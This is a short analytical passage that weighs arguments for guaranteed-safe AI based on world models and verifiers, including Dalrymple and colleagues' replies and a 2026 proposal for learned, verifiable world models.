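Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage over a test with unwritten assumptions, though the assumptions may still be false. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI that pursues one plan can correct its mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to account for every harmful effect before the system acts.

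*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience in a form that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work that measured the error of such models, but presents the combined system as a vision for future research. Engineers already write adequate world models by hand for some aircraft controllers, where they know or control the operating environment. A dose limit is a similarly narrow case, but nobody has yet written a full specification or an adequate world model for an assistant that advises the public on any subject.
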